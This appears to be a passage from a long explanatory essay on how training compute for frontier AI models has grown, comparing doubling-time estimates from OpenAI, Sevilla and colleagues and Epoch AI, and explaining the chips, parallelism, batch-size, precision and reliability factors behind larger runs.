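In their main analysis, though, Sevilla and colleagues kept the AlphaGo models and explained the disagreement by splitting the data into two groups. They argued that from late 2015 large companies began to spend far more on a few flagship models, starting with AlphaGo, while all other models continued on their earlier trend. The flagships started with 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as the rest, and their compute then grew more slowly. On this account, OpenAI's growth rate was too high because OpenAI fitted one trend line to both groups, which made the jump between them look like very fast growth.

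The authors had some evidence that spending had broken from its earlier trend. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, all more than they would have expected from earlier budgets. But each estimate is lower than the one before, which fits just as well with AlphaGo Zero being a one-off.

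A more basic objection is that the "large-scale era" may be an artefact of the grouping, since colouring in the highest points of any scatter plot makes them look like a separate band. Sevilla and colleagues first marked by eye the models that looked exceptionally large, then looked for a rule that would select them. Under that rule, a model's compute must be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale, for models published within two years of it. They also list 13 models that could reasonably go on either side, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and Google's Switch Transformer. That is a lot for a group that has 16 members in one of the paper's tables, 19 in another and 20 in a third.

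When the authors lowered the threshold for large-scale models from 0.76 to 0.54, the group grew from 20 models to 32, but its doubling time rose only from 10.3 months to 11.6. The growth rate therefore doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. This cannot show that the large models were a different kind of project, because a threshold that moves with the average will always pick out a group of models at the top, whatever the companies were doing.

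Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models", and that the apparent slowdown among the large ones might be noise. They also suggested possible causes if the slowdown was real, including the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of spreading one model over many machines, and limited budgets. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a short summary of their paper, calls the three eras one of its "more speculative contributions". It is firmer about the overall pace, concluding that many analyses built on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards fast growth by about a factor of two.

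### Testing the estimates on later models

The 3.4-month trend failed badly as a forecast. From AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to mid-2025 is about 93 months, or 27.4 doublings:

1.5 × 10^23 × 2^27.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run then known, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend had predicted 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP, about 50,000 times as much. The Grok 4 estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI based it largely on vague public statements from xAI, but the forecast would still be far too high even if the estimate were off by a factor of a hundred. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million. At the same price per operation, the predicted run would have cost about $25 trillion. When OpenAI argued in 2018 that absolute limits were still far away, it estimated that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

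OpenAI thought the trend could last for "several more years", but it expected costs to limit growth eventually and warned that past growth could not show how long the trend would continue. Stanford University's AI Index repeated OpenAI's growth figure, and Lohn and Musser used it to project costs in order to argue that growth at this pace could not last.

Some of the overshoot comes from the starting point. A doubling every 5.7 months, starting from AlphaGo Zero, would also have given too much by mid-2025, about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, or some 25 times the estimate for Grok 4. GPT-3 is a fairer place to start because it was the largest language model of its time and a much more typical system. From its 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, the competing estimates lead to very different places:

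| Doubling time | Forecast for March 2023, in FLOP | Forecast for mid-2025, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^28 |
| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale) | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 24 months (the low end of Lyzhov's "more than two years") | 8 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual model | 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |

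The match with 5.7 months is closer than expected, given how uncertain the compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are. The GPT-4 estimate alone is too uncertain to rule out even the 9.9-month trend. Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence against that trend because Meta published its compute. If compute had doubled every 9.9 months from GPT-3, it would not have reached Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP until early 2026, but Meta released the model in 2024.

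Sevilla and colleagues' doubling time of 5.7 months described regular-scale models. Their separate growth estimate for the largest models, the group that GPT-3 and GPT-4 belong to, turned out too low. Epoch AI's 2024 update dropped the large-scale category and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at the time of their release. Compute for these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7, doubling about every five months. Changing the cutoff to any number from the top five to the top twenty hardly affects the rate. Compute for notable models as a whole grew 4.1-fold a year, doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is similar, with compute doubling every 5.2 months.

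OpenAI and Lyzhov were both partly right about a change of pace. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to the growth in compute, using only models with at least a tenth of the previous record-holder's compute. The bent line, with slower growth in the later years, fitted far better. The two fits differed by 32 on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters, and Lohn counted a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

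Lohn's selection rule is sensitive to outliers such as AlphaGo Zero, because one huge model raises the threshold for every model after it. But when Epoch AI repeated the test on the ten largest models at each time, it still found evidence of a slowdown without the AlphaGo models, though the difference fell from 38 to 21. It dates the slowdown to around 2018, with a plausible range from late 2016 to 2019. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that compute grew quickly at first because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, and that growth slowed beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP because researchers then needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

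These later checks partly depend on the 2022 study. Lohn used Epoch AI's database, which began as the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, so any mistakes in the early entries could affect the later checks as well. The models released since the 2022 study, however, were not in its sample.

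## Has the growth continued since 2023?

Training compute for the largest publicly known models kept growing at close to its earlier pace until mid-2025. There is less evidence after that, because outsiders have few details from which to estimate the compute of 2026's leading models.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, again the five largest at the time of release, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, or a doubling time of between 4.6 and 6.0 months. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the upper rate by about 7,800.

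The estimate starts in 2020 because compute for language models grew unusually fast before then, as they started small and were catching up with the largest models in other fields. A line fitted from 2017 would mix that catching up with the slower growth that followed. Epoch AI found in its 2024 update that compute for notable language models rose 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Among the ten largest language models at each time, growth slowed to about 5.0-fold a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3) around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3.

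Two or three years of data are not enough to show whether the pace has changed. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI's best estimate was 4.4-fold growth a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. The current estimate may also include little data from 2026. Epoch AI puts the total rise along its trend line since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At fivefold a year, that rise takes 5.7 years, so a trend line starting at the beginning of 2020 would end in autumn 2025.

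### The record runs

The table shows the largest training runs for which Epoch AI has an estimate. It leaves out a few record-setting runs between GPT-3 and GPT-4, such as Google's PaLM.

| Model | Release | Training compute, in FLOP | Multiple of the row above | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | | published size and data |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70 | second-hand reports on chips and time |
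| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | benchmark scores and hardware details |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9 | training time, hardware and xAI's statements |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 | xAI's statements, often vague |

GPT-4.5 might also belong in the table. It came out in the same month as Grok 3, and the hardware evidence is consistent with training compute anywhere from 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, so OpenAI may briefly have held the record without anyone outside the company knowing.

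The increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 is much smaller than the likely error in either figure, and smaller than xAI's own account might suggest. *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (Palazzolo) reported the company's statement that it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If Grok 3 used little, ten times as much could still be a small amount, and chips do less arithmetic per hour in this kind of training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. On those assumptions, an hour of chip time yields roughly half as many FLOP in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

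A September 2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also listed Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana as the largest known data centre, but Epoch AI's November figures put Colossus 2 at about twice that size, so the summary may not have been fully up to date.

### Two ways to draw the line

A simple check on the growth rate is to compare two models and count the doublings between them. From AlexNet in September 2012 to Grok 4 in July 2025 is 154 months:

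5 × 10^26 / 4.7 × 10^17 ≈ 1.06 × 10^9, or about 30 doublings

154 / 30 ≈ 5.1 months per doubling, or fivefold a year

This almost exactly matches Epoch AI's estimate. Even if the Grok 4 figure were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the doubling time would still be between 4.9 and 5.4 months.

Starting from GPT-3 gives a slower rate. From May 2020 to July 2025 is 62 months:

5 × 10^26 / 3 × 10^23 ≈ 1,670

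1,670^(12/62) ≈ 4.2-fold a year

An error of a factor of three matters more here, and would put growth anywhere from 3.4-fold to 5.2-fold a year, a range that just includes the fivefold trend. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would have reached 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2025, about two and a half times the estimate for Grok 4.

The two rates can both be right. A line between records depends on only two models, and GPT-3 was a very large one for its time. A line fitted through the five largest models at each time also takes in the ones just behind the leader. If the typical frontier model used a tenth as much compute as the record-holder in 2020 and a quarter as much in 2025, the group would have grown two and a half times as much as the records did. Over 62 months, that is exactly the difference between 4.2-fold and fivefold a year. (The tenth and the quarter are invented for illustration.)

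The fitted line better summarizes what leading developers were doing, and it hardly changes with the size of the group. The line between records shows more directly how large the biggest run was, but one bad estimate can distort it.

### How many models have passed the thresholds?

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It labels only nine of those estimates "High-precision", with fourteen "Low-precision" and ten "Speculative". Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, only an argument that the model probably passed the threshold. For instance, the list includes OpenAI's video model Sora because it outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more chips. Another 22 models probably fell below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

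Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, which came out later, is a third. The Claude figure, 1.5 × 10^26, is a guess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI used that to estimate a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for the larger Opus 4. On a logarithmic scale, half of that range is below 10^26.

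Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would reach about 30 by the start of 2027, or 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. These counts treat all versions that share one large training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, count as one.

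Even a complete count of models above a fixed compute threshold would be a poor test of whether the largest training runs are still growing. The count rises as slower developers cross the threshold, even if the leader's runs have stopped growing.

### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more training compute with each whole-numbered generation, and another such increase from GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

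The reason seems to be that extra post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models than extra pre-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost only another $4 million and, with reasoning methods, would help at least as much. The new methods could also match the original model's performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. This tenfold saving is a rough figure that varies by benchmark. The $200 million is probably too low for GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI expects that run to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4's, which cost about $500 million.

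Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 mostly because it was short of time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which take longer on a larger model, and OpenAI would have needed more good training problems than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, but Epoch AI doubts that this was the deciding factor, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a small one.

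Chips were also scarce. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Epoch AI's data analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months, during which OpenAI could not have used them for experiments or for serving customers. Josh You thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible". The article also relies on Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5, so it helps explain that analysis but does little to confirm it.

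Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute can grow a great deal without much effect on the total, but only while it is a small share. By one estimate, it grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and tripling it from there would roughly double the total. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of data or problems to train on. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but Epoch AI's published record of the largest runs is not enough to tell whether the prediction was right.

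The largest known training runs were still growing when GPT-5 came out, because xAI had released Grok 4 a month earlier. But GPT-5 showed that the best model is not necessarily the one trained with the most compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of less than 1.6-fold a year, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year.

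### Final runs, experiments and inference

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The final runs for its released models made up roughly $500 million of this, or about 7% of the total. The rest of the research and development spending went to other work, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

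These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors before the year was over, and they depend on some guesswork about accounting. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, research and development would total $7 billion, and the final runs would make up an even smaller share.

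GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the final-run cost. The middle values of Epoch AI's ranges, about 63,000 H100s for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour, give a cost of roughly $390 million. The ranges also allow a third of that or three times as much.

Denain and Wu later found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP of each company's models, converted it to chip-hours and then to dollars, and compared the result with the company's research and development spending. To allow for the delay before release, they matched each period of spending with models that came out a quarter later.

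| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments used to develop them. Z.ai's share may be too high because the bill it disclosed covers rented computing but not research on its own machines.

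All three figures are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably larger, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs had 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 18% of the FLOP.

Direct measurements exist for one much smaller project. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) covers the complete computing record of Moshi, a speech model. The final run took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the research and development compute, depending on the part of the model and the stage of training. Most of the rest went to a few large runs, with 13% of the runs using 89% of the compute. The 42% of runs that took less than one GPU-day used very little.

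### Is the largest run still the right measure?

The largest final run is a practical measure because researchers can estimate it in the same way for AlexNet and Grok 4, and it refers to a definite product. Total research compute has no comparable historical record. Outsiders know it for only a few companies, mostly in dollars, and OpenAI has not explained where it draws the line between "training" and "research". If final runs had always taken a constant share of research compute, both measures would show the same growth rate.

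GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. Comparing only the two models would therefore give the false impression that OpenAI was scaling down.

Larger data centres also make it easier to use compute for many training runs instead of one. Lee calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs in a month. A developer might use that capacity for one very large model or for dozens of large experiments, but only the single model would set a record for training compute.

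Total research compute is also an incomplete measure, because developers learn from one another. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's compute budget doesn't include the compute that went into Claude. The same problem arises within a company when a large model generates training data for a small one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's.

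The largest training run is still the better measure for 2012 to 2024, chiefly because it is the only one with a long record. Since then, total research compute has become the better guide to how much developers are investing in new models, and by that measure growth has clearly continued. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. Both figures include inference, however, so they show only that the companies had the money for larger runs.

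### The missing models of 2026

It is much less certain whether the largest runs have also kept growing. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 62 important models up to August 2026 and found compute estimates for all 35 models with openly available weights. It found none for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. Costa chose the models for a particular analysis, so the proportions do not describe the whole industry, but they do show that the missing estimates are for closed models.

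These gaps could distort the measured trend. Closed models include most of those likely to have set compute records, so a trend line fitted without them will mostly reflect open models, which are often smaller. Growth could then appear to slow when only disclosure had changed. Filling the gaps by assuming that the old trend continued would create the opposite problem, because the estimates would show continued growth even if it had slowed.

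At fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The machines for a run approaching that size existed. Ninety days on all 470,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Indiana campus, at half their rated 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, would give:

470,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Some outside observers have used similar arithmetic to guess that the leading models of 2026 were trained with about 10^27 FLOP. These guesses reflect what a developer could have done with its chips, which were also used for other work. In autumn 2025, however, You told Transformer that he did not expect another pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If the guesses are right and such a model appeared in spring 2026, record training compute would have grown about fourfold a year since GPT-3, slightly slower than it had up to Grok 4.

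The next record may come from Grok 5, which was due in early 2026 but had not appeared by early December. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. The 6-trillion-parameter model would have twice as many parameters as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, but that is not enough to estimate its training compute. With as much training data as Llama 3.1 and every parameter active, it would take 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4. With the same data but only the same share of parameters active as in Trinity Large, it would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than GPT-4.

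## What made the larger training runs possible?

Developers have trained larger models by using more chips per run, training for longer and using faster chips. Epoch AI estimated how much each factor contributed among 63 frontier models released from 2018 on. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at the time of its release, and it excluded models fine-tuned from an existing one.

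| Factor | Growth in one year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per run | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply, so the shares have to come from their logarithms, which add up. For chips per run:

ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 0.525 / 1.294 ≈ 41%

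Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.65-fold a year, but training compute in the same sample grew 4.17-fold a year. The figures differ because some models have missing data. A developer may publish the number of chips but not the length of the run, for example, so Epoch AI had to fit each trend to a somewhat different set of models. When it took only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a trend to the products, it got 4.27-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17-fold.

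The ranking of the factors is less certain than the table suggests, because the ranges for chips and training time overlap. Among the five largest models at each time, chips per run account for 48% of the growth. A later Epoch AI estimate also gives training time a smaller part, finding that it grew only about 1.4-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth of training compute over those years at 4.8-fold a year and attributes about a third of it to longer runs. Applying the logarithmic method to the 1.4-fold and 4.8-fold rates gives only 21%.

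Chips per run and speed per chip together grew about 2.4-fold a year. This is close to the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found in a separate set of data on the performance of leading AI supercomputers.

Utilisation could be a fourth factor, but Epoch AI left it out. Only 22 of the models had an estimate. Among them, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval from no growth to 1.2-fold, which would account for about 7% of the total growth. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so it could not have driven growth for long. It is more remarkable that it didn't fall, because chips in a large cluster are far more likely to be held up waiting for one another. AlexNet's two graphics cards ran at about 31% of their rated speed, and the 16,384 chips behind Llama 3.1 ran at about 40%.

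### Spreading one model over many chips

In 2016 Google used 800 GPUs for an automated search for better network designs, and in 2024 Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3.1, a twentyfold increase according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. The comparison understates the change because Meta's GPUs all worked on one model, while Google's search trained 12,800 separate networks, by OpenAI's count, so most of its GPUs exchanged little data.

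Training a large language model takes many chips because a single chip is too slow and has too little memory. Training GPT-3 on one V100 would take about 288 years, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Adam, the usual method for updating the weights, needs about six times that much additional memory for the values it stores.

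In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Each copy calculates a gradient, which shows how the error changes with each parameter. The copies then average their gradients and make the same adjustment before starting the next batch. This exchange happens only once per batch, but it covers every parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter, one while the copies add up their gradients and one while they share the result.

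Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices within a layer across several chips. The chips compute parts of the layer's result at the same time, then must exchange and combine them before continuing. In the version that Narayanan and colleagues used, each transformer layer needs two of these exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A model with Llama 3.1's 126 layers would need 504 for every small portion of data. Such frequent exchanges require very fast links, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server.

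Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers, called a stage. Chips pass on only the output of their last layer, which is a small amount of data, but they spend some of their time idle. The last stage has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first stage later waits for the backward pass to return. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages:

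idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + microbatches)

With 16 pipeline stages, chips are idle 94% of the time if the whole batch goes through at once, 48% if it is split into 16 microbatches and 32% if it is split into 32. Narayanan and colleagues reduced this further by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, so that work reaches the last chip sooner. With 16 microbatches and eight groups per chip, idle time falls from 48% to about 10%, but the chips make about eight times as many transfers. A newer schedule can remove the idle time altogether. In the backward pass, each chip calculates gradients for its layers' inputs and for their weights. The previous stage needs only the input gradients, so chips can delay calculating the weight gradients until they would otherwise be idle.

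The methods work best together. Narayanan and colleagues used tensor parallelism within each server of eight GPUs, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism across copies of the model. On 3,072 A100 chips, a trillion-parameter model ran at 52% of the chips' rated speed. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed, even with fast links. Tensor parallelism alone had worked well only up to about 20 billion parameters, because larger models had to be split across servers connected by slower links.

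### How Meta divided Llama 3.1

Meta used these three methods for Llama 3.1 405B, and added context parallelism, which divides a long passage of text among chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the number of parts for each method, and their product is the number of chips:

| Chips | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Passage length, in tokens | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 43% |
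| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 38% |

In the middle row, each copy of the model occupies 8 × 16 = 128 chips, and there are 128 copies. Every chip is responsible for about 3.2 billion parameters, so it has to receive about 6.3 billion numbers when the copies average their gradients. At four bytes per number, this takes about half a second over the cluster's 400-gigabit links. If each chip had somehow held the whole model, the exchange would have taken more than a minute. The calculation for one batch of 16.8 million tokens took much less than that:

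6 × 405 × 10^9 × 16.8 × 10^6 / (16,384 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6 seconds

Here 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s is the speed that Meta measured per chip.

Meta matched each type of parallelism to the speed of the network links. It kept tensor parallelism inside servers, where Nvidia's fast NVLink connects eight GPUs. GPUs within a group of 3,072 could all communicate at full speed, but the links between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that. Meta therefore used data parallelism over the longest distances, since GPUs can fetch weights in advance and send gradients while they calculate. Data parallelism's tolerance for slow links may also help explain how developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

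When Meta doubled the number of chips, the run went about 1.9 times as fast rather than twice as fast, because utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. The batch stayed the same size, so each copy of the model had 16 passages instead of 32 and fewer microbatches to keep its pipeline busy.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to divide among chips. Developers place different experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism, and each token has to travel to the chips with its experts and back. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, without optimisation, this traffic takes up to 60% of training time for models such as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs a lot of memory relative to the computation it does. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took up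 about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Mixture-of-experts models need less compute for a given quality, but it is harder to keep the chips busy while training them.

### Why batch size sets a limit

Data parallelism cannot use more copies of the model than there are examples in a batch. Developers can enlarge the batch, but beyond some point the extra examples add little. A gradient from a small batch is mostly chance, so doubling the batch makes each adjustment almost twice as useful. Two very large batches produce nearly the same gradient, and combining them is mostly wasted work. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived an approximate formula for this:

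progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale measures how much gradients vary between examples, relative to the size of the average gradient. A training step makes 9% of the maximum possible progress when the batch size is a tenth of the noise scale, 50% when the two are equal, and 91% when the batch size is ten times the noise scale. The first tenfold increase therefore makes each step 5.5 times as effective, but the second makes it only 1.8 times as effective. The batch size at which returns begin to fall quickly is called the critical batch size.

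The formula predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on eight tasks, from recognising images to playing the video game Dota 2. But its derivation assumes a simpler update method than Adam. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, using OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took saved versions of two models, trained each a little further with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the result. The limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

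Meta's final batch size for Llama 3.1 was the same. Meta also started with smaller batches, of 4 million tokens, and went to the full size only after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. When Merrill and colleagues enlarged the batch while training a model with a billion parameters, they got a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps.

Llama 3.1's batch of 2,048 passages limited Meta to 2,048 copies of the model, which would have taken about 262,000 chips. At that limit, each pipeline would have had only one passage to work on, and without interleaved layers its chips would have been idle 94% of the time. Efficiency would have suffered well before Meta reached that many chips.

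The limit has changed, however. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data, and much less with model size. Their largest model had 1.2 billion parameters, so applying the result to frontier models requires extrapolation. If the result holds, developers who trained on more text could also use larger batches, and therefore more chips.

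### Faster chips

The H100's rated speed with 16-bit numbers is 7.9 times that of the V100. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.41-fold a year, that increase takes six years. In practice, speed rises in steps as developers move from one generation of chips to the next.

Much of the speed of both chips comes from matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. These circuits multiply and add small blocks of numbers at once instead of handling pairs of numbers separately. But Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* found that some GPU entries in a 2018 training competition ran at as little as a tenth of the chips' peak speed, and suggested that the V100 entries may not have been making full use of the matrix units. Google's TPU chips reached 31% and 45% of peak speed on two models.

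Lower precision also makes chips faster. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's rated speed and halves the memory and network capacity each number takes up. Epoch AI's decomposition uses the rated speed for each run's number format, so part of the 1.41-fold growth comes from developers switching formats. Epoch AI also credits lower precision with an eightfold reduction in the power needed for a given amount of training compute.

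A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so small rounding errors could build up over trillions of tokens. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, limits these errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. The training software also rounds some numbers up or down at random, with odds that make the errors cancel on average. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens almost matched an 8-bit version, though it was slightly worse at coding.

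Nvidia has since used the 4-bit format for larger models. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it copied the model at three points in the run, switched the copies to 16-bit arithmetic and trained them on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's error stayed within 0.4% of theirs. This tests the format directly, but only briefly, because the 16-bit copies started with everything the model had learned in 4 bits. There is less public evidence at the scale of the largest runs. The smaller model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has 12 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens of training data, which comes to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Llama 3.1's compute.

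A chip's arithmetic speed is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. An H100 can do about 10^15 multiply-adds per second with 8-bit numbers but can move only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to and from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to perform about 299 multiply-adds for every byte it moves. The chip uses each number more often when it multiplies larger matrices, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that square matrices need about 900 rows and columns to reach this ratio. Splitting a model among more chips gives each chip smaller matrices, so memory speed, as well as network speed, can limit training.

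### Keeping a long run going

A training run that lasts months on thousands of chips will have breakdowns, and because the chips work in step, one faulty GPU can stop all of them.

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the data and settings, and 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, or about one every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's rate as a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

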